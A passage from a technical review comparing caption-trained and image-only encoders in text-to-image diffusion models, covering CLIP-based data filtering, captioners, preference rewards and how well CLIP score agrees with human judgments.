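Tests that use category labels might miss an advantage of training on captions, because a label contains little language. Three studies since the start of 2026 have compared the two kinds of encoder in generators that follow text prompts.

In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.4-billion-parameter diffusion transformer to generate features from SigLIP 2, features from the image-only encoder WebSSL, or latents from FLUX's VAE. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used representation alignment with CLIP and with DINOv2, using the best layer for each.

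Agarwal, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation*, used encoders in the training loss instead. Their generator, JiT-T2I, predicts the clean image directly in pixels. The usual loss is the squared difference from the true pixels, which gives an error in a face the same weight as an equally large error in a cloud. The team added a second term that compares a frozen encoder's features for the predicted and true images.

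| Study | Measure | Caption-trained encoder | Image-only encoder | No pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | GenEval (higher is better) | SigLIP 2: 49.5 | WebSSL: 46.0 | 39.6 |
| Tong and colleagues | DPG-Bench (higher is better) | SigLIP 2: 76.9 | WebSSL: 72.8 | 70.5 |
| *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* | FID (lower is better) | CLIP: 4.42 | DINOv2: 4.67 | Not given |
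| Agarwal and colleagues | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | SigLIP 2: 52.55 | DINOv2: 47.88 | 66.84 |

Tong and colleagues provide the best evidence that captions help, because the two benchmarks they used, GenEval and DPG-Bench, measure whether images match their prompts. WebSSL achieved about two thirds of SigLIP 2's improvement over the VAE on GenEval, but only a little over a third on DPG-Bench. Captions are a plausible reason for the rest, since features that already separate the things captions distinguish should be easier to generate from a caption. But the two encoders also differ in size and training data, so something else could be responsible.

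The FID result is weaker evidence. The paper concludes from it that CLIP's features are better for making images consistent with text, but FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts, and the difference is only 0.25. The result does show that the encoder with better classification accuracy, here DINOv2, isn't always better for generation.

Agarwal and colleagues found the reverse order, but their measure compares images using DINOv2's own features, which favours a generator trained to match them. They warn that this is not a controlled experiment. LPIPS, an older measure of how similar two images look, is a fairer comparison for SigLIP 2. Its network was trained to classify 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures, while SigLIP 2 was trained on a collection of 10 billion images. Adding LPIPS to the loss gave a distance of 48.65, better than the 52.55 with SigLIP 2. After twice as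 much training, the generators trained with DINOv2, LPIPS or SigLIP 2 all had distances between 38 and 41, and the one with none of them was at 49.20.

So most of the benefit doesn't depend on captions, and features learned from images alone do at least as well when the generator receives category labels. When it receives text prompts instead, training the encoder on captions may improve how well images match the text, but only one of these studies measured that for both kinds of encoder.

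### Captions without contrastive training

Captions can still be a good way to organise image features, even without a contrastive loss. LILIE, the main subject of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, is a small encoder that learns only from captions. It turns an image into an equally large set of numbers, from which the image can be recovered exactly. Training adds noise to these numbers, and a vision-language model has to write the image's caption from the noisy version. The encoder can succeed only by making whatever the caption mentions stand out above the noise.

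Using LILIE in the loss lowered the distance from 66.84 to 53.01, about as much as SigLIP 2 did. With a smaller generator, the distance was 80.24 without LILIE, 65.86 with LILIE trained on real captions and 82.06 with a control version trained on random strings of tokens, so the improvement depended on meaningful captions.

LILIE learned from the same 100 million captioned images as the generator, so the generator gained from a second use of its own training pairs. But the vision-language model that wrote the captions added some knowledge from its earlier training, possibly through a contrastively trained image encoder.

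### Restoring the lost detail

The identifiability theorems imply that the pooled vector of an ideal contrastive encoder would lose details that never appear in captions. The theorems don't cover the patch vectors that representation autoencoders use, which keep a surprising amount of detail. Tong and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct images and measured the FID between the originals and the reconstructions.

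| Encoder | ImageNet | Varied photographs | Images of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.435 | 0.702 | 1.621 |
| WebSSL (image-only) | 0.388 | 0.558 | 1.372 |
| SDXL's VAE | 0.930 | 1.168 | 2.057 |
| FLUX's VAE | 0.288 | 0.410 | 0.638 |

SigLIP 2 loses more detail than WebSSL on every kind of image, as one would expect if training on captions encourages an encoder to discard it. But SigLIP 2 still reconstructs images better than SDXL's VAE, which was trained only to reconstruct images. FLUX's newer VAE is clearly the best, especially at reconstructing text.

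Part of the problem with lettering was the decoder. A decoder trained on 64 million ordinary and synthetic images scored 2.406 on images of text (lower is better), only slightly better than the 2.640 scored by one trained on ImageNet alone. Adding 9 million images of text to the training data lowered the score to 1.621. The encoder hadn't changed, so its features must have contained information about the letters that the earlier decoders had not learned to use.

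An encoder that keeps more detail isn't necessarily better for generation. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, MAE's reconstructions were the most accurate, with an FID of 0.16 against 0.49 for DINOv2 and 0.53 for SigLIP 2, but its generated images were the worst of the three. When generating images from prompts, the generator with SigLIP 2 scored almost ten points higher on GenEval than the one with FLUX's VAE, even though SigLIP 2's reconstructions were poorer. That lead shrank with further training on a small set of high-quality images. In a test of two ways to do this further training, the best generator with the VAE scored 78.2 and the worst with SigLIP 2 scored 79.4.

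Some systems generate detail that the image features lack. The decoder in BLIP3-o, for example, is a diffusion model, so it can fill in a plausible texture where the 64 CLIP vectors don't specify one. This is fine for a new picture but not for editing a photograph that has to stay recognisable. Tong and colleagues describe two designs that keep the real detail instead. SVG adds a second encoder to capture detail the first one misses, and VTP includes reconstruction in the encoder's training.

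REPA largely avoids the problem, because the encoder influences only the generator's internal features and the VAE still supplies the detail. The losses Agarwal and colleagues added are safe for a similar reason, as long as the pixel loss remains. When they removed it and trained on encoder features alone, the distance rose from about 50 to more than 3,000 with both DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. Very different sets of pixels can have nearly the same features, whether or not the encoder learned from captions. LILIE, which can't lose information because its transformation is reversible, still reached 55.78 without the pixel loss.

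## How CLIP affects systems that do not contain it

Imagen and Qwen-Image follow prompts without a CLIP text encoder, but both were trained on captioned images selected partly with CLIP-style models. Their success therefore doesn't prove that contrastive training was unnecessary. CLIP-style models also affect generators through the programs that caption training images, the reward models developers use for tuning, and the scores they use to compare versions.

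### How LAION chose its pairs

LAION built its collections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It looked for images with alt-text, the description a page provides for people who can't see the picture, and dropped texts of fewer than five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes. It then used CLIP ViT-B/32 to compare each image with its text. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) discarded every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold the team chose by looking at examples. *LAION-5B* used thresholds of 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for the rest, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs.

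These thresholds are not natural boundaries between matching and mismatched pairs. DataComp, a later collection, kept the 30% of its pool with the highest similarities. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that the resulting threshold was 0.281 with CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 web pairs have a caption that describes the image. If a filter of this kind keeps 80 of those and 20 of the other 800, it discards 90% of the pairs, and the share of good captions among the rest rises from 20% to 80%. The captions are then much more useful to a generator trained on the remaining pairs. But the filter also discards 120 good pairs. It probably discards good pairs about rare concepts more often, because CLIP performs worse on those concepts.

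CLIP's other weaknesses also affect the selection. It is poor at judging which of two objects has which colour, so it will keep many pairs whose captions get such details wrong. *LAION-5B* also warns that CLIP sometimes gives an offensive caption a higher similarity score than a harmless one, and that filtering may therefore strengthen CLIP's existing biases.

LAION used CLIP a second time to find attractive pictures. Its aesthetic score is a linear function of the CLIP image embedding $f(x)$:

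$$\text{aesthetic score} = w\cdot f(x) + b$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from human ratings. This score ignores the caption, so it draws only on what CLIP's image encoder has learned. Stable Diffusion used images selected for their aesthetic score in 905,000 of its roughly 1.34 million training steps. More recently, *BlendFusion* (2026), a method for making training images with 3D software, also offers both CLIP score and LAION's aesthetic score as optional filters.

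### CLIP-filtered data in systems without CLIP

Imagen trained on about 460 million image-text pairs from Google's own collections and about 400 million from LAION-400M. LAION used CLIP to select the pairs in LAION-400M, so nearly half of Imagen's data had passed a CLIP filter. Saharia and colleagues also filtered part of the data to remove noise and undesirable content, but they don't name the method.

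Qwen-Image's developers applied such a filter themselves. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages of data filtering. In one stage, the developers took the images that still had their original captions and used Chinese CLIP and SigLIP 2 to remove those that did not match their captions.

CLIP also affected the training data of MOSS-Image, a newer 5-billion-parameter generator whose text encoder is the language model Qwen3.5-9B. Its developers advise others to "annotate rather than filter", and they removed only duplicates and AI-generated images from the public collections they combined. But the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) lists 1.19 billion records from Re-LAION, a safety-checked edition of LAION-5B, among about 3.2 billion in total, so more than a third of the data had passed LAION's CLIP threshold years earlier.

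CLIP can also affect a system whose training images include pictures made by generators that use CLIP. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open training set of 103.8 million images. About 46 million come from LAION, excluding images with an aesthetic score below 5. FLUX.1-schnell generated another 4.4 million, and models in the FLUX.1 family receive a pooled vector from CLIP.

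### Experiments that vary the filter

The size of the filter's effect is harder to establish than its presence. *DataComp* (2023) tested a range of CLIP thresholds, but it used the filtered data to train CLIP models, which it judged on tasks such as classifying images, so its results are only weak evidence of how filtering affects generators.

Dufour, Besnier and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment on a generator in *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion*. Their text encoder was a frozen FLAN-T5 XL, so CLIP could not help by encoding the prompt. They used a CLIP-style model to sort the training pairs into eight groups by image-caption similarity, then trained one generator on all the pairs and another without the three groups with the lowest similarity. Filtering improved the FID from 91.9 to 85.8 and the CLIP score (cosine similarity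 multiplied by 100) from 25.96 to 26.52.

Both gains are modest, and neither measure is independent of CLIP. The team computed this FID from CLIP's features instead of Inception's, and a generator trained only on pairs with high CLIP similarity will tend to produce such pairs. Some of the data also came from LAION, so the "unfiltered" generator was not trained on the worst web captions.

Dufour and colleagues got a better FID, 69.4, by keeping all the pairs and giving the generator each image's similarity to its caption as an input. The generator could then learn what pictures look like from badly captioned images, which would be lost if the pairs were discarded, without learning to rely on their captions.

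Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *LACON*, using 110 million images. Their filter combined an aesthetic score with measures of watermarks, sharpness, brightness and visual complexity. They trained 1.6-billion-parameter generators on different shares of the data, using the same amount of computation for each.

| Training data | GenEval (higher is better) | DPG-Bench (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
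|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest filter, about 5% kept | 58.3 | 73.4 | 14.0 |
| Mild filter, about 65% kept | 68.0 | 76.1 | 13.1 |
| No filter | 67.0 | 75.4 | 13.5 |
| No filter, but the generator receives the quality scores | 70.9 | 77.3 | 12.0 |

Mild filtering helped slightly, but severe filtering did a lot of harm. However, the experiment did not filter by how well image and text match. Such filtering would have been very unlikely to show a benefit, because GPT-4o had written new captions for every image.

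MOSS-Image found that a further filter could also do harm. Its developers took Re-LAION with mostly new captions and kept the 43% of images that met limits on size, brightness, watermarks and similar properties. The GenEval score fell from 0.648 to 0.624, and the text-rendering score from 0.524 to 0.118. Each figure comes from a single training run of a small early model, but the drop in text rendering is too large to dismiss.

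None of these experiments restores the pairs that LAION's original threshold removed. A direct test would be to train one generator on a random sample of the raw web pairs and another on an equally large sample of pairs that passed the CLIP filter, then have people judge the images. No such test seems to have been published, so it remains unmeasured how much LAION's filter contributes to image generation.

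### Captioners with contrastive image encoders

New captions make the original filter less important, because it no longer matters whether the web text described the picture. But they reintroduce contrastive training through the model that writes them. For example, Betker and colleagues describe DALL-E 3's captioner as a language model that receives a CLIP embedding of the image, and they pretrained it with a contrastive loss alongside the usual loss for predicting words. DALL-E 3's training captions could therefore include only information about the image that a contrastively trained encoder had passed to the language model.

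Many open captioners also have image encoders that derive from contrastive training. Aubin and colleagues used four captioners for MONET. ShareGPT4V-7B contains CLIP's own image encoder, and the encoders of Florence-2 and InternVL3 descend from contrastively trained ones. Google has not published enough about the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to determine whether its encoder does too. BlendFusion's captions come from Qwen3-VL, whose image encoder started from SigLIP 2.

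This dependence is easy to overstate. A captioner usually works from an encoder's patch vectors, which retain far more information than the pooled vector, and further training on detailed descriptions can teach it to describe details that don't affect CLIP's matching. An encoder trained on images alone might work just as well. Testing this would require training two captioners that differ only in their image encoder, captioning the same pictures with both, and training a generator on each set of captions. The computing time required is one reason to expect few such experiments. Building MONET took about 175,000 GPU hours, 79% of which went to captioning.

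### Ranking and tuning

CLIP's influence through ranking finished images is the easiest to rule out. DALL-E relied on this ranking. Schuhmann and colleagues also used it when they tested LAION-400M with a small copy of DALL-E, keeping the 8 of 128 images per caption that CLIP ranked highest. Imagen's published comparisons used random samples without ranking.

Preference models such as PickScore are a less visible form of the same idea, since several of the best known are CLIP models with additional training. Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, list PickScore, which started from a CLIP ViT-H/14 and learned from about 500,000 generated images, and HPSv2, which started from an OpenCLIP model of the same size. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the similarities of two images to the prompt, and $\tau$ is the temperature, such a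 model estimates the probability that people prefer the first as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp(s_1/\tau)}{\exp(s_1/\tau)+\exp(s_2/\tau)}$$

This is CLIP's loss for choosing an image, reduced to a batch of two. The wrong image is now a less popular picture for the same prompt, whereas in CLIP's original training it was a picture of something else.

Developers can use these models as rewards, adjusting a generator's weights so that its images score higher, or use them to choose images for a final round of training. Either way, the weights of a generator with no CLIP encoder can partly reflect what CLIP learned. But the information about taste came from human votes, so CLIP deserves only some of the credit.

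*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) describes tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on real photographs, with and without using PickScore to pick the best 512. Tuning on unselected photographs matched an established method of learning from human preferences on most measures, and selection mainly made the results steadier and slightly better. This suggests that choosing images with PickScore helps but isn't essential, though the experiment doesn't test a CLIP-free system, because the generator has a CLIP text encoder.

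### How well CLIP score agrees with people

If developers keep whichever version has the higher CLIP score, CLIP influences the field even when it is absent from the generator, the data and the captions. For example, Betker and colleagues used CLIP score to compare types of training caption for DALL-E 3.

CLIP score can favour systems that use CLIP because they may learn to produce images that score well in ways people don't notice or don't like, as Ganz and Elad's altered noise images did. This bias can arise without anyone intending it, because training a generator to produce images with particular CLIP embeddings is very close to training it on what the score measures.

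In a 2026 paper at the computer-vision conference WACV, Koo and colleagues compared several automatic measures with human preferences on three sets of images. The table below counts the pairs of systems that CLIP score ranked in the same order as people did.

| Benchmark | Systems | Pairs in the same order | Highest CLIP score | Its place with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 10, counting real photographs | 7 of 45 | LAFITE | 10th |
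| PartiPrompts | 4 | 3 of 6 | Karlo | 4th |
| MS-COCO prompts | 9 | 17 of 36 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3rd |

Guessing would get half of the pairs right. On HPDv2, CLIP score did so much worse than guessing that its reversed ranking would have been a good predictor. The study gives a correlation of 0.63 for this benchmark, but that figure is squared, and the correlation itself is about −0.80.

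LAFITE and Karlo each ranked first by CLIP score but last in human ratings. LAFITE uses CLIP's image encoder during training to evaluate its images, and Karlo follows the unCLIP design, so both learned to produce images with suitable CLIP embeddings. We would expect these rankings if CLIP score favours such systems.

The HPDv2 result is somewhat suspect, however, because real photographs scored only 13.1 with their own captions. On the same scale, the other two benchmarks gave scores of about 31 to 33, and Ganz and Elad's pure noise averaged 20. Scores that low suggest a calculation error, perhaps from pairing images with the wrong prompts. The PartiPrompts result doesn't have this problem, but it compares only four systems.

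The results for newer systems are therefore the most useful. In the supplement to *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, the squared correlation between CLIP score and human ratings for the nine systems is 0.00. People liked FLUX.1 [dev] best, with an Elo rating of 1083, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 least, with 664. These ratings imply that FLUX.1 would win about 92% of comparisons between the two. Yet FLUX.1 had the lowest CLIP score of the nine, 30.72, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 31.21. Both systems contain CLIP, so a bias towards CLIP-based designs does not fully explain why CLIP score ranks them in the opposite order from people.

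Some of this disagreement would exist even if CLIP score perfectly measured how well an image matches its prompt, which is all it is meant to measure. The human ratings came from a public website where people chose the image they preferred, which depends on beauty as well as on the prompt, and their prompts were not the ones used for the CLIP scores. But the nine systems' CLIP scores are all within about one point of each other, so they are of little use for judging which system is better.

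CLIP score is also unreliable for long prompts, because CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens. Aubin and colleagues compared automatic scores with human votes on machine-written captions and found that CLIP score agreed poorly with the votes on long captions. LongCLIP, a version that accepts longer texts, agreed better.

Training on human preferences corrects much of the problem. HPSv2, a CLIP model trained this way, ranked 29 of the 36 pairs of newer systems in the same order as people did. CLIP's features evidently contain much of the information people care about, but plain cosine similarity uses it poorly.

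### Comparisons that people judged

These doubts don't undermine Imagen's comparison of text encoders, because human raters judged the images and preferred those made with T5-XXL to those made with CLIP on DrawBench. Saharia and colleagues chose human ratings partly because CLIP is bad at counting. CLIP-filtered training data doesn't undermine the result either, because if the filter favoured captions that CLIP encodes well, it would have helped the CLIP version.

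The finding that classifier-free guidance beats CLIP guidance is equally secure, since human raters preferred classifier-free guidance even though CLIP score favored CLIP guidance. The comparison of unCLIP with GLIDE needs a small qualification because, although people judged the images, Ramesh and colleagues chose the sampling settings using a linear model on CLIP features, trained to imitate human ratings of photorealism. They did this for both systems, and GLIDE still matched captions slightly better, so the conclusion probably stands.

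The encoder comparisons since 2025 are less reliable because they rely mainly on automatic tests. Even GenEval uses CLIP to identify the colours of objects. CLIP is good at this task, which is much simpler than judging a whole prompt, so any bias should be small.

Some abilities can be measured without CLIP. MOSS-Image's developers had generators render passages averaging 1,340 characters, then used text-recognition software to measure what share of the words or characters appeared in the picture. MOSS-Image scored 96.3%, and a 2025 version of Qwen-Image scored 64.9%. CLIP score would not work for this test because it would leave out most of each passage.

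### What a system without CLIP would require

A clean test would start from raw web pages and build two generators that differ only in whether contrastive training played any part in making them. Developers of the CLIP-free generator would have to select image-text pairs at random or with an older kind of filter, write captions with a model whose image encoder learned without a contrastive loss, avoid rewards such as PickScore, and exclude images made by generators that had used CLIP. The two training sets would need to be the same size, so that the amount of data could not explain a difference in the results. People would judge the results. Switching the filter and the captioner separately would take four generators and show which matters more.

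Wang, Fan and Pan trained a toy generator on random word vectors. It meets the main conditions because a program made its training images and captions, but it can draw only two coloured shapes.

At a realistic scale, GLIDE with classifier-free guidance comes closest to being free of CLIP's influence, since it has its own text encoder and Nichol and colleagues didn't rank its samples with CLIP. It was trained on the same image-caption pairs as DALL-E. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* reports that OpenAI selected these pairs from an older dataset by filtering out captions that were too short, not in English or mostly boilerplate.

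GLIDE is thus good evidence that a generator could reach the best quality of 2021 with little or no help from contrastive training. There is no otherwise identical model trained on CLIP-filtered data to compare it with, so we can't tell how much such data would have improved it. GLIDE also doesn't settle whether a generator could reach the quality of 2026 in the same way, because current systems depend far more on data selection and rewritten captions, and contrastively trained models are commonly used for both.
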